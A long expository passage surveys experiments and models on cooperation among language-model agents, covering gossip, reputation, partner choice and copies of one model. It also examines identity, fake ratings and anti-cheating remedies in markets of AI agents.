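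Gao and Raffo also instructed their agents to maximise their points, so that instruction cannot account for the contrast with *CoopEval*. But they also told each agent that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and they required a one-letter answer with no reasoning. Either could have made the agents less strategic. Their payoffs also favoured cooperation somewhat more, since a cooperator gave its partner three times what it gave up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*. In a single round, though, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in both games.

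The choice of model probably matters most. GPT-4o cooperated in one-shot games where newer models defected under the same instructions. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found larger differences in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, which repeated an earlier human experiment with nine open models. Each agent had four neighbours on a grid of 625 sites. It earned 7 for cooperating with a cooperator, 10 for defecting against one, and nothing against a defector. This is the weak game with T at about 1.43, close to the value that Vainstein and colleagues used for moving agents. Although the payoffs and grid were the same for every model, cooperation levels differed widely, and Qwen3-32B cooperated the most.

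Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it to compare fixed neighbours with neighbours reshuffled at random every round. On the grid, it cooperated 29 per cent of the time with fixed neighbours and 24 per cent with reshuffled ones. On a network where some agents had many more neighbours than others, it cooperated 31 and 36 per cent of the time, respectively. Random reshuffling had no consistent effect. The agents could not choose their neighbours in either condition.

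### Gossip about assigned partners

Records helped much more in an experiment where agents could comment on one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a donation game in which one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the help. After each encounter, the recipient sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Future donors can read these messages before deciding whether to help. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own long-term payoff.

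| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower averages come from runs that differed widely, with standard errors of more than 20 percentage points for Qwen3 and Gemini. The published scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times, although the instructions described an endless game.

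These agents could not choose partners, but they could do something similar by refusing to help a known defector. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Zhu and colleagues also added a pair of agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair because they checked public messages against their own experience.

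Gossip supported cooperation only when future payoffs mattered. In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts for self-interested players, while some chat models cooperated anyway. Reasoning models also cooperated less when the prompt gave future payoffs less weight. A model that defects in a one-shot game may therefore cooperate readily when a good reputation would raise its later payoffs.

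That makes the low cooperation with changing partners in *CoopEval* harder to explain. The results may differ because gossip includes a judgement of past actions as well as a record of them. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 without saying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after they explained the code, several models cooperated less than with full messages. The agents in *CoopEval* saw only lists of actions and had to decide for themselves which defections were justified. However, the two experiments also used different models and games, and Zhu and colleagues' agents wrote reflections on their strategy between rounds.

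### Agents that choose their links

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let agents partly choose their partners. Eight agents started with one dollar each and played 16 rounds on a small network. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents. After every round, the program offered agents a random neighbour to keep or drop, or a random stranger to add or skip, and showed them that agent's last move. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment with people, agents could reject a partner but could not search for one.

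The agents ran on the small models Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3. With two agents per model, overall cooperation ranged from 66 to 76 per cent, depending on the starting network. Mistral agents cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time on every network, and Phi-3 agents at most 37 per cent.

Agents could rewire in every condition, so we cannot tell from these figures whether rewiring raised cooperation. Mistral might have cooperated just as much on a fixed network, since other small models cooperated freely with partners they could not choose. Agents seem to have excluded few others. Each of the eight agents could have at most seven neighbours, and the average rose from 6.25 to 6.5 on the densest network and from 2.5 to 5 on the sparsest. Most agents therefore ended up linked to most of the others, even though two of the eight usually defected.

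Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on the third type of network to its random structure, but that network also started with the fewest links. An agent that cannot afford to cooperate with all its neighbours has to defect. If a cooperator has six neighbours and they all defect, it pays 30 cents a round, so its dollar lasts three rounds. If it has only two or three neighbours and they all defect, the dollar lasts at least six rounds. Some of the defection on the denser networks may therefore have come from agents running out of money.

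Cooperation in the experiment was 65 per cent with a neutral prompt, 93 per cent with an instruction to maximise society's wealth, and 89 per cent with an instruction to maximise the agent's own wealth. The self-interested instruction thus raised cooperation among these models, whereas most of the models in *CoopEval* defected under a similar instruction. It also applied to decisions about links, so the agents may have cooperated to keep their partners, but we cannot tell without a fixed network for comparison.

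### Reputation and links together

In RepuNet, a system that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built for groups of language model agents, reputation influences both how agents act and whom they meet. Twenty agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini, start without links and play in pairs with the conventional payoffs. After an encounter, each agent:

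1. writes a short assessment of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1;
2. updates an assessment of its own reputation;
3. decides whether it wants to meet that partner again;
4. decides whether to tell another agent what happened.

An agent that hears gossip can revise its assessment of someone and cut an existing link, but it cannot form a link with an agent it has never met. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and measured cooperation at the end of three different scenarios:

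| What agents have | Prisoner's Dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Keeping investment agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperators formed dense clusters and agents with poor reputations became isolated. Gossip added little once agents had reputations. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of gossip was positive, so agents seldom used it to warn others about defectors. The Prisoner's Dilemma result also held with two other models. Cooperation reached 95 per cent with both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10 and 25 per cent respectively without the system.

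The prompts described ten agents as altruistic and ten as self-interested, so these runs did not begin with universal defection. The full system protected the altruists and also led the self-interested agents to cooperate. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86 per cent of their games to bring the total to 93 per cent, even if every altruist always cooperated. Without reputations or gossip, most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating.

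The ability to choose partners cannot explain this difference, because agents without RepuNet also formed links and played through them. The two conditions differed in what agents knew and recorded about one another. Reputation could have worked by helping agents pick partners, by telling them when to defect, or by making them think about how others saw them. The last possibility is a real concern because the prompts asked agents to judge reputations, including their own, partly by willingness to help and cooperate. An agent that repeatedly reads such an assessment of itself may cooperate more even if it cannot choose its partners.

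To isolate the effect of partner choice, Ren and colleagues would have needed a comparison group that kept the same reputations but met partners at random. Another group that could leave a partner but not choose the next one would have separated the effect of leaving from that of choosing. The experiment with people that varied the price of information came closer, because it changed only how participants could screen new partners. None of the language model experiments described here makes such a comparison. The two that let agents choose links also used small or low-cost models for their main results.

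### Moving between neighbourhoods

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, studied movement itself, using a variant of Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. In it, 225 agents live in nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's payoff depends only on how full its block is, rising from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falling to 0.5 in a full one. The best outcome for everyone is 25 agents per block.

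An agent can gain by making a move that harms the others. Suppose one block has 20 agents earning 0.8 each and another has 30 earning 0.9 each. An agent that moves from the first to the second raises its own payoff to 0.88. But the payoff of each of the 19 agents it leaves behind drops to 0.76, and that of each of the 30 it joins drops to 0.88, so the total payoff falls by 1.28.

The prompts asked agents to consider both their own payoff and the total, and let them decide how to weigh the two. Populations of DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reached the best possible total, while those of o1-mini and o3-mini reached only about 86 per cent of it. That shortfall and the inequality between blocks are both what one would expect if seven blocks held about 32 agents each and the other two were empty. Agents would be stuck in this arrangement because the first to move into an empty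 block would earn only 0.04.

In some runs, agents could also post on a public message board. With the board, o1-mini reached 93 per cent of the best total, but o3-mini's result hardly changed. In the o1-mini runs, the most popular message was a request for agents to keep densities balanced by staying where they were.

Like Helbing and Yu's agents, these agents could see conditions elsewhere before they moved, but they had no cooperators to look for or defectors to avoid. All residents of a block affect one another equally, and the dilemma is whether to move. Li and colleagues show that when the prompt mentions the common good, some models will accept a lower payoff to improve the distribution of a population, but the experiment does not test whether movement would help cooperators find each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

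### Populations of copies

Many agents may run on the same language model, which could make leaving defectors less effective at supporting cooperation. In Russell and colleagues' model, leaving defectors makes cooperation advantageous only if agents differ enough in how often they cooperate, and copies of one language model may all cooperate at the same rate.

Copies of a language model can have the same policy, meaning the same rule for turning a prompt into an action, and still act differently. Suppose 100 copies remember nothing and each cooperates with a probability of 0.5. The variance in their cooperation rates is zero, but in any round about 50 cooperate and 50 defect, so the population seems to contain two types. An agent that leaves a defector for an apparent cooperator still faces a partner that cooperates half the time.

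Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how much individual cooperation rates varied among copies of Llama 4 on the fixed grid. The standard deviation was 0.069, compared with 0.170 among people in the same game, giving variances of about 0.005 and 0.029. In Russell and colleagues' model, cooperation is certain to be worthwhile over many rounds only if the benefit times the variance exceeds the cost. The benefit would therefore have to be more than about 210 times the cost for the copies and 35 times for the people. These ratios are only illustrative, because the players responded to their neighbours instead of cooperating at fixed rates.

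Even the small spread among the copies may be mostly due to chance. If every agent cooperated independently with a probability of 0.29 in each round, the standard deviation in their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would be about 0.064. Giving the copies different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are, produced a similar distribution. Qwen3-32B agents also differed from one another less than people did.

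Agents that run on the same model can still follow different policies. The descriptions in RepuNet gave copies opposite goals, and Fardnia and colleagues' prompts moved average cooperation from 65 to 93 per cent. Copies that work for different principals will often have different instructions, which can provide the variation that exit depends on. Agents built on different models can also behave almost identically. In the one-shot games of *CoopEval*, models from four companies nearly always defected, so an agent that left one of them would usually have met another defector.

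The variance condition assumes that a partner's next action does not depend on how the agent treated it. If copies instead remember their partners and condition their actions on that shared history, exit can support cooperation even when they all follow the same policy, because a lasting partnership can be worth more than a new one. Under the trust-building rule described earlier, for example, a partner that has completed the opening rounds is worth more than a stranger.

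If copies also receive identical inputs and always give the same answer to the same input, they act identically. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two such copies can only both cooperate or both defect, so each earns R or P and neither can exploit the other. Tewolde and colleagues list cooperation based on similarity among the mechanisms that future tests could add. Their prompts did not tell agents whether they were facing a copy, and in one-shot games the newer models defected against their copies as they did against everyone else. In repeated play, once two copies make different choices, their prompts contain different histories, so identical policies no longer guarantee identical actions.

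## Identity and reputation in markets of AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers kept the records, and agents could not discard a bad record or fake a good one. In an open market, an AI agent's operator can register it again under a new name and register many other agents to praise it.

Choosing partners by their records therefore depends on conditions that those experiments assumed. An agent must keep the same identity long enough for others to link it to its past behavior. The record must be hard to forge, or defectors will look like cooperators. Starting over under a new identity must also carry a penalty. Otherwise, a defector can discard its bad record and return to hit-and-run defection, as if nobody kept records.

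### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when players can take new names for free. In their model, players meet at random each period and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. A public record shows everything each name has done. After each period, a fixed share of players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

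If players can't change names, a simple rule supports full cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except a player that broke the rule in the previous period. A player that breaks the rule gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next period, when its partner defects. So breaking the rule brings no net gain if the player has at least an even chance of still playing then.

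A player that can freely change its name can escape this punishment. Suppose 10 per cent of players leave each period, so a player stays for ten periods on average. A player that always cooperates earns 1 per period, or about 10 in total. A player that defects every period, then takes a new name and is welcomed as a newcomer, earns 2 per period, or about 20 in total.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who defect against it part of the time. In a large population that makes no mistakes, with 10 per cent leaving each period, established players must defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time to remove the gain from defecting and re-registering. A newcomer then averages about −0.05 in its first period, while an established player averages 1.06. A player that defects and re-registers gains 1 and, if it is still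 there in the next period, loses 1.11. It has a 90 per cent chance of staying, so its expected loss is 1, which cancels the gain. With lighter dues, players would gain by defecting and re-registering.

These dues fall on honest newcomers too. In this example, they lower the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95 per period. If 25 per cent of players left each period, the average would fall to 0.86, so free names reduce payoffs more in a market with rapid turnover. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. If players instead trusted all newcomers and agreed to stop cooperating for ever once anyone defected, a single accidental defection would end cooperation for everybody.

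Dues waste less than the trust-building rule described earlier, under which both partners defect in the opening rounds. When an established player exploits a newcomer, its gain offsets part of the newcomer's loss.

Markets that give every member a reputation score can achieve the same effect by choosing the score newcomers start with. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes setting this score as high as possible while keeping a new identity worth less than it costs to get. Under this rule, newcomers can start no higher than the worst-rated members if a new identity is free.

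### A test market with lasting identities

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market in which language model agents hire one another and cannot change their identities. It has 25 agents, five each running on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM 4.7 Flash. Each agent specialises in one of five skills, such as coding or data science. The tasks come from existing benchmarks, so the researchers can score the work. Each of the 24 rounds has these steps:

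1. Every agent receives tasks that it must hire someone else to do, and posts them.
2. Other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a plan.
3. The poster chooses a bid by its price, its plan and the bidder's record.
4. The winner does the work.
5. The poster inspects the result and pays between half and all of the agreed price.

The market then adds the payment to the agents' records. Every six rounds, it removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest. A poster can keep up to half the price by underpaying, which is similar to the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But bidders can see its record and avoid it.

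Over ten runs, when one agent had hired another, the second had also hired the first far more often than the roughly 8 per cent expected by chance. This was true of all five models. In a random network, the share of links that go both ways equals the share of possible links in use, so 8 per cent corresponds to about 48 of the 600 possible links among 25 agents. But the number of trading pairs grew during the runs, which would have raised the rate expected by chance. Agents with complementary skills might also hire each other without considering their past dealings.

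Posters that had paid a larger share of their agreed prices tended to end up wealthier. The correlation was 0.438, so payment history statistically accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in final wealth. Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually marginalises posters that pay badly.

That is plausible. Paying in full directly makes a poster poorer, so something else must explain why good payers ended up richer. They may have attracted better contractors. But wealthy agents may also find it easier to pay in full, or a model that judges work accurately may also do better work and earn more. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues would have needed an otherwise identical market with hidden payment records.

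In one test, agents could see which model a potential partner ran on. Trade between different models fell sharply, but neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved. Agents can therefore choose partners using information that doesn't help them find better ones. In another test, replacing agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth. This may be because lasting partnerships need time to form, but faster replacement also changed which agents were in the market.

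### Fake feedback in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

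An owner can get around the ban on self-rating by using a second account, or wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

Changing a score is also cheap. For the typical agent, one top rating is enough to lift the average above 90 out of 100. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with recorded payments had received 70 cents. The registry's own summary is a simple average, and individual ratings have practically no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

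To find suspect ratings, Xiong and colleagues traced the reviewers' money. A new wallet needs funds for transaction fees, and the blockchain shows which account first supplied them. They flagged groups of reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder, then recalculated the scores without those reviewers' ratings:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
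| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange, for example, may have received their first funds from one account. In the largest groups, though, the reviewers' behaviour makes coincidence unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73 per cent of these gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets then did nothing more.

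Among agents that still had ratings after the suspect ones were removed, the suspect ratings had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores. The standard includes a warning against averaging all ratings and leaves it to other services to calculate reliable scores, but those services would still have to start from the same ratings.

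Forged records also let defectors avoid the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. Established players can impose these dues on newcomers because a new name has an empty record. If a defector can fill that record with praise for a few cents, it can re-register and pass as an established agent.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Even an agent with a genuine record may do better by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose customers give it more business when it has good ratings backed by a long history. In each period, the agent either serves its customers honestly for a fee or takes part of the money they entrusted to it. If it takes the money, it can abandon its identity and start again under a new one with little reputation.

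A better reputation gives the agent more future fees to lose, but it also puts more money within its reach. The simplest case to calculate is one in which reputation changes so slowly that an agent's business stays almost constant. Let

- V be the business the agent handles per period, and V₀ what a new identity would attract;
- f be its fee and θ the amount it could take, both as shares of its business;
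- K be the cost of starting again;
- β be the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to the present one.

If the agent would serve honestly under its new identity, then honest service pays at least as well as cheating once when

fV/(1 − β) ≥ θV − K + βfV₀/(1 − β).

The left side is the value of all the agent's fees if it stays honest. The right side is the money it takes by cheating, minus the cost of starting again under a new name, plus its later fees under that name.

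Gatta and colleagues' simulations mostly use a fee of 6 per cent, a possible theft of 70 per cent and a restart cost of 0.05. An agent's business, V, can be at most 1, and a new identity starts with 0.01. With β = 0.95, an honest agent's fees are worth 1.2V, well above the 0.7V it could steal, so it stays honest however much business it has. With β = 0.9, its fees are worth only 0.6V, and cheating pays once V exceeds about 0.45. Such an agent serves its customers honestly while it is small and cheats once its reputation has brought in enough money, so a long record of small, honest jobs is not enough reason to trust it with a large sum.

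The danger grows if a new identity can recover its old business quickly, for instance by buying fake ratings. In the extreme case V₀ equals V, and the condition becomes

K ≥ (θ − f)V.

β has dropped out, so caring about the future no longer keeps the agent honest. At the same values, cheating pays whenever V exceeds about 0.08, even for the agent with β = 0.95 that would otherwise never cheat.

These thresholds are exact only when reputation barely changes from one period to the next, and Gatta and colleagues found that they become less accurate as reputation changes faster. In their simulations, cheating was generally profitable in more situations when the agent could keep its identity and part of its reputation afterwards. A market therefore deters cheating better by removing a cheater's identity than by only lowering its score, provided that a new identity has to start with the lowest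 reputation.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

The proposed remedies make cheating or re-registering more expensive, but honest agents bear some of the cost. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent can lock up a deposit in proportion to its business, which it loses if it cheats. Suppose β = 0.9 and locking up money costs the agent 3 per cent of the deposit per period. When reputation changes slowly, a deposit of 10 per cent of the agent's business removes the temptation to cheat at every level of business and costs an honest agent 5 per cent of its fees. If a new identity could recover all its old business at once, an agent with the greatest possible business would need a deposit of about 61 per cent, which would cost it 30 per cent of its fees.

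Deposits therefore work best when a cheater also loses its reputation. Newcomers have little business, so they need to lock up only a little money. But deposits make each customer less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that even agents that stay honest then provide lower quality.

Someone also has to decide when an agent has cheated. In Liu and colleagues' market, posters underpaid 14 per cent of the work that earned at least half marks. If a judge wrongly confiscated a 10 per cent deposit at the same rate, an honest agent would lose 1.4 per cent of its business, equal to almost a quarter of a 6 per cent fee. Hiring an independent evaluator for every job is often impractical. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluation services can have minimum charges of around a dollar, while a typical payment between agents is one cent.

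An entry fee does not require a judge. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of players leave each period, a fee of 1.11 per name would deter defecting and re-registering as well as dues do, and other players could trust newcomers immediately. The market could share the fees among its members, so that an honest player that stays for an average time gets its money back, though one that leaves early would get back less than it paid.

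Entry fees work poorly when some participants are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who care one hundredth as much about money as poor ones. A fee that deters the wealthy from re-registering must be at least 111, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 over its whole time in the market. A lower fee would let more poor players in but would not stop the wealthy from cheating and re-registering. Even a one-dollar fee could deter an honest newcomer that earns one cent per job.

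*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Others could then see when several agents belong to the same principal. This would make it harder to escape a bad record or invent reviewers. A market could then trust newcomers from the start, as it can when players cannot change names. Xiong and colleagues likewise recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account.

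With verification, newcomers face paperwork and a loss of privacy instead of poor treatment by other agents, and anyone who cannot get verified is shut out. Friedman and Resnick propose a way to protect privacy. An intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per market, using a cryptographic signature that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. The person stays anonymous but cannot start again with a second certified name. People could still borrow or buy other people's identities, and verification does not measure the quality of an agent's work.

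Payment records are another way to tell genuine customers from fake ones. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a payment. A payment alone is weak evidence, because someone who controls both buyer and seller gets the money back and loses only the transaction fee. Ramji and colleagues therefore calculate a separate rating for each buyer. They start from the providers the buyer already pays, find those providers' other customers, and see who else these customers pay. A cheat can get a good rating only by spending real money at providers the buyer already uses.

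They tested the method on 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million. The best-performing version's top-ranked new provider was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent when they ranked providers by number of customers. Manipulating the method cost 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers spent, whereas manipulating a standard method that counts shared customers cost 0.9 per cent. But a provider with no customers in common with the buyer gets no rating, so an honest newcomer first has to find someone willing to hire it without one. The method also assumes that the buyer's existing providers are honest, and it would not stop a trusted provider from deciding to cheat.

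Limiting the size of each deal addresses that last problem more directly. *AgentValve* (2026) caps the money a buyer puts at risk, basing the cap on trust links between agents instead of a public score. Creating fake identities does not raise the cap. Newcomers could then start with small jobs. In the example above with β = 0.9 and no deposit, an agent whose total business stayed below 0.45 would have no reason to cheat. However, the cap would have to apply to the agent's combined business with all customers, and it would also prevent some agents from taking larger jobs that they would have done honestly.

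## Which assumptions of the grid hold for deployed AI agents

Even a market with reliable identities and honest records would differ from a grid in other ways. The grid results suggest a simple argument about deployed AI agents:

1. On a partly empty grid, the ability to move can help cooperators and, under some rules, lets them take over a population of defectors.
2. Choosing and dropping partners in a deployment works like moving on the grid.
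3. AI agents that can choose their partners will therefore escape from mutual defection.

The first premise is true only under some rules. Random movement can also destroy cooperation, and in Helbing and Yu's simulations escape required agents that compared sites, copied successful neighbours and occasionally cooperated by chance. The second premise assumes that deployments share the features that made movement useful. Many don't, although some of the differences favour cooperation:

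| On the grid | In many deployments | Effect of the difference on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent meets only nearby agents | Software can contact anyone it can find | Mostly hurts |
| Each site holds one agent | One agent can serve many partners, and its operator can copy it | Helps whichever type attracts more partners |
| An agent treats all its neighbours alike | It can treat each partner differently | Mostly helps |
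| Agents copy successful neighbours | Training, prompts and operators set behaviour | Slows the spread of both cooperation and defection |
| Moving costs little or nothing | Switching partners can be costly or impossible | A small cost can help, but being unable to leave hurts |

### A defector that can contact everyone

When a five-by-five block of cooperators is surrounded by empty sites in the weak game at T = 1.4, a defector that steps next to the middle of one side earns 1.4, while the cooperator it touches earns 3. If agents copy the best earner they can see, the defector starts cooperating and joins the block.

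Now suppose the defector can contact all 25 cooperators at once, while they keep only their original neighbours. The defector earns 35 and no cooperator earns more than 4, so all 25 copy it and cooperation ends after one round. If the cooperators can also contact one another, each earns 24, which is still less than the defector's 35. Cooperation also ends if agents compare average payoffs per partner, because the defector averages 1.4 and a cooperator at most 1.

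The group can survive if its members drop the defector before they copy anyone. The defector then earns 35 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperators who are all in contact earn 24 every round and have a higher total after two rounds. Shared records give little protection against the first round of defection, because a defector that approaches everyone at once has already exploited them before anyone can report it.

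Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, give a general condition for how few partners agents need. In their model, all agents interact equally often in total, and payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. With N agents that each have k neighbours, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators if

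(N/k − 2) × b > (N − 2) × c.

For selection to favour cooperation among 100 agents, the benefit must exceed about 4.3 times the cost if each agent has four neighbours, 12 times if each has ten, and 49 times if each has 25. With 50 or more neighbours, no benefit is large enough. These thresholds apply to two of the four copying rules that Allen and colleagues studied. Under the other two, selection never favours cooperation.

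When agents divide their time unequally, k becomes an effective number of neighbours that depends on how often each pair interacts. Suppose each agent has half its interactions with one partner and spreads the rest evenly over 50 others. Its effective number of neighbours is 1/(0.5² + 50 × 0.01²), or about 3.9, although it has 51 partners. So agents that can reach everyone may still have small neighbourhoods if they keep returning to the same few partners and mostly copy those partners too.

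Some AI agents can already search widely, but they don't necessarily contact everyone they find. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes Agentverse, a hosting platform whose public registry listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents could search for businesses, question them and buy from them. Most of the language models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found, however many the search returned.

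The agents mostly bought from whoever made the first offer, so these few contacts did not form a protective neighbourhood. First offers won 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and with most models third offers hardly ever won. In such a market, a defector could gain more by answering quickly than by earning a good record. However, the simulation had no repeated dealings for agents to learn from, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier.

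Losing the grid's neighbourhoods may also matter less for language models than for agents that imitate. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) placed models in networks like those that had supported cooperation among people. The models responded less to their neighbours' behaviour than people do and did not work out what the network made possible, so the network did little to protect cooperation. Newer models might respond differently.

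### Serving many partners

On most grids, a defector can enter a cluster of cooperators only through an empty site, and can then exploit at most four neighbours. Software agents have no such limit, so a defector can exploit more partners, but a cooperator can also serve more. Partners that leave a defector can therefore go straight to any cooperator they know of, whereas an agent on the grid needs an empty site next to a cooperator.

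Whether cooperators or defectors gain more depends on how many new victims a defector can find. With the conventional payoffs T = 5 and R = 3, a cooperator with 20 lasting partners earns 60 per round. A defector whose partners all leave after one round needs 12 new victims per round to earn as much. If nobody shares records, the defector would run out of victims after about eight rounds in a market of 100 cooperators, but could continue for 3,000 rounds in a market of 36,000. Shared records are therefore more necessary in a large open market than in a small one, because leaving a defector protects only the agent that leaves.

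Operators can also copy an agent that is in demand. A cooperator can then expand without first converting any defectors, and so can a profitable defector. Physical machines are closer to the grid in this respect. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot can be in only one place at a time, so a robot doing a job for one partner is unavailable to others.

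### Treating each partner differently

On the grid, an agent that retaliates against one defector also defects against its cooperating neighbours. Software can easily keep a history for each partner and respond to each one separately.

Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023), in *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency*, tested the freedom to choose a separate action for each neighbour with 735 people on a fixed grid. Some players had this freedom, while others had to choose one action for all their neighbours. A cooperator gave up 2 points so that a neighbour received 6, as in the experiment where students moved around a grid. Cooperation made up 14 per cent of choices when nobody could choose separately, compared with more than 80 per cent when everybody could, according to Kobe University (2025).

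The payoffs may explain this. A player with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 10 by cooperating with all of them and 12 by defecting only against the defector. Defecting against all four earns 18 in that round, but it gives the three cooperators a reason to stop cooperating. Two defectors earn nothing from each other in this game, so defecting against a defector has the same effect on payoffs as cutting the link. Players could therefore get much of the benefit of leaving a partner without moving.

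Players with more freedom already cooperated more in the first round, so learning from retaliation can't explain the whole increase. They may have expected others to cooperate because retaliation could target individuals. In the group where everyone was free, most players were conditional cooperators, who typically answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

The freedom to treat each partner differently does not help in every model. Jia and colleagues cite one in which cooperation is highest when only some agents have this freedom, and another in which it can reduce cooperation on networks where some agents have many more partners than others. In *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (2020), each agent has a separate strategy for each partner and imitates what its most successful neighbour did to it. Cooperation and defection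 then coexist, and which is more common can change over time. Defectors can also treat partners differently. An agent could treat customers who publish reviews honestly and cheat those who don't, and the second group couldn't use its good record to predict how it would treat them.

### What replaces imitation

Unlike the imitating agents on the grid, a deployed agent doesn't usually change its behaviour because another agent earned more. Its training, its prompt and its operator's decisions determine what it does, so a defector may keep defecting after it loses its partners, and a cooperator may keep cooperating while others exploit it.

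Without imitation, both defection and cooperation spread less easily from agent to agent. This especially weakens the case for escape, which depended on imitation in Helbing and Yu's simulations.

Operators may also imitate by adopting the models and prompts that earn the most. A platform can build imitation into its rules, as Liu and colleagues did when they had their market replace its poorest agent with a copy of the richest. Operators and platforms can compare agents across a whole market, whereas most network models assume that agents learn from the partners they play with, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) note in *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*.

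If operators compare the average earnings of cooperators and defectors across the market, the assortment condition, (u − v) × b > c, determines which type spreads. Comparing across the market can help or hurt cooperation. The cross of five defectors on Nowak and May's grid grew although its members earned less on average than the cooperators, so operators comparing those averages would have chosen cooperation. In other cases, a cluster of cooperators survives only because its members see one another's high payoffs, and market-wide comparison would remove that protection.

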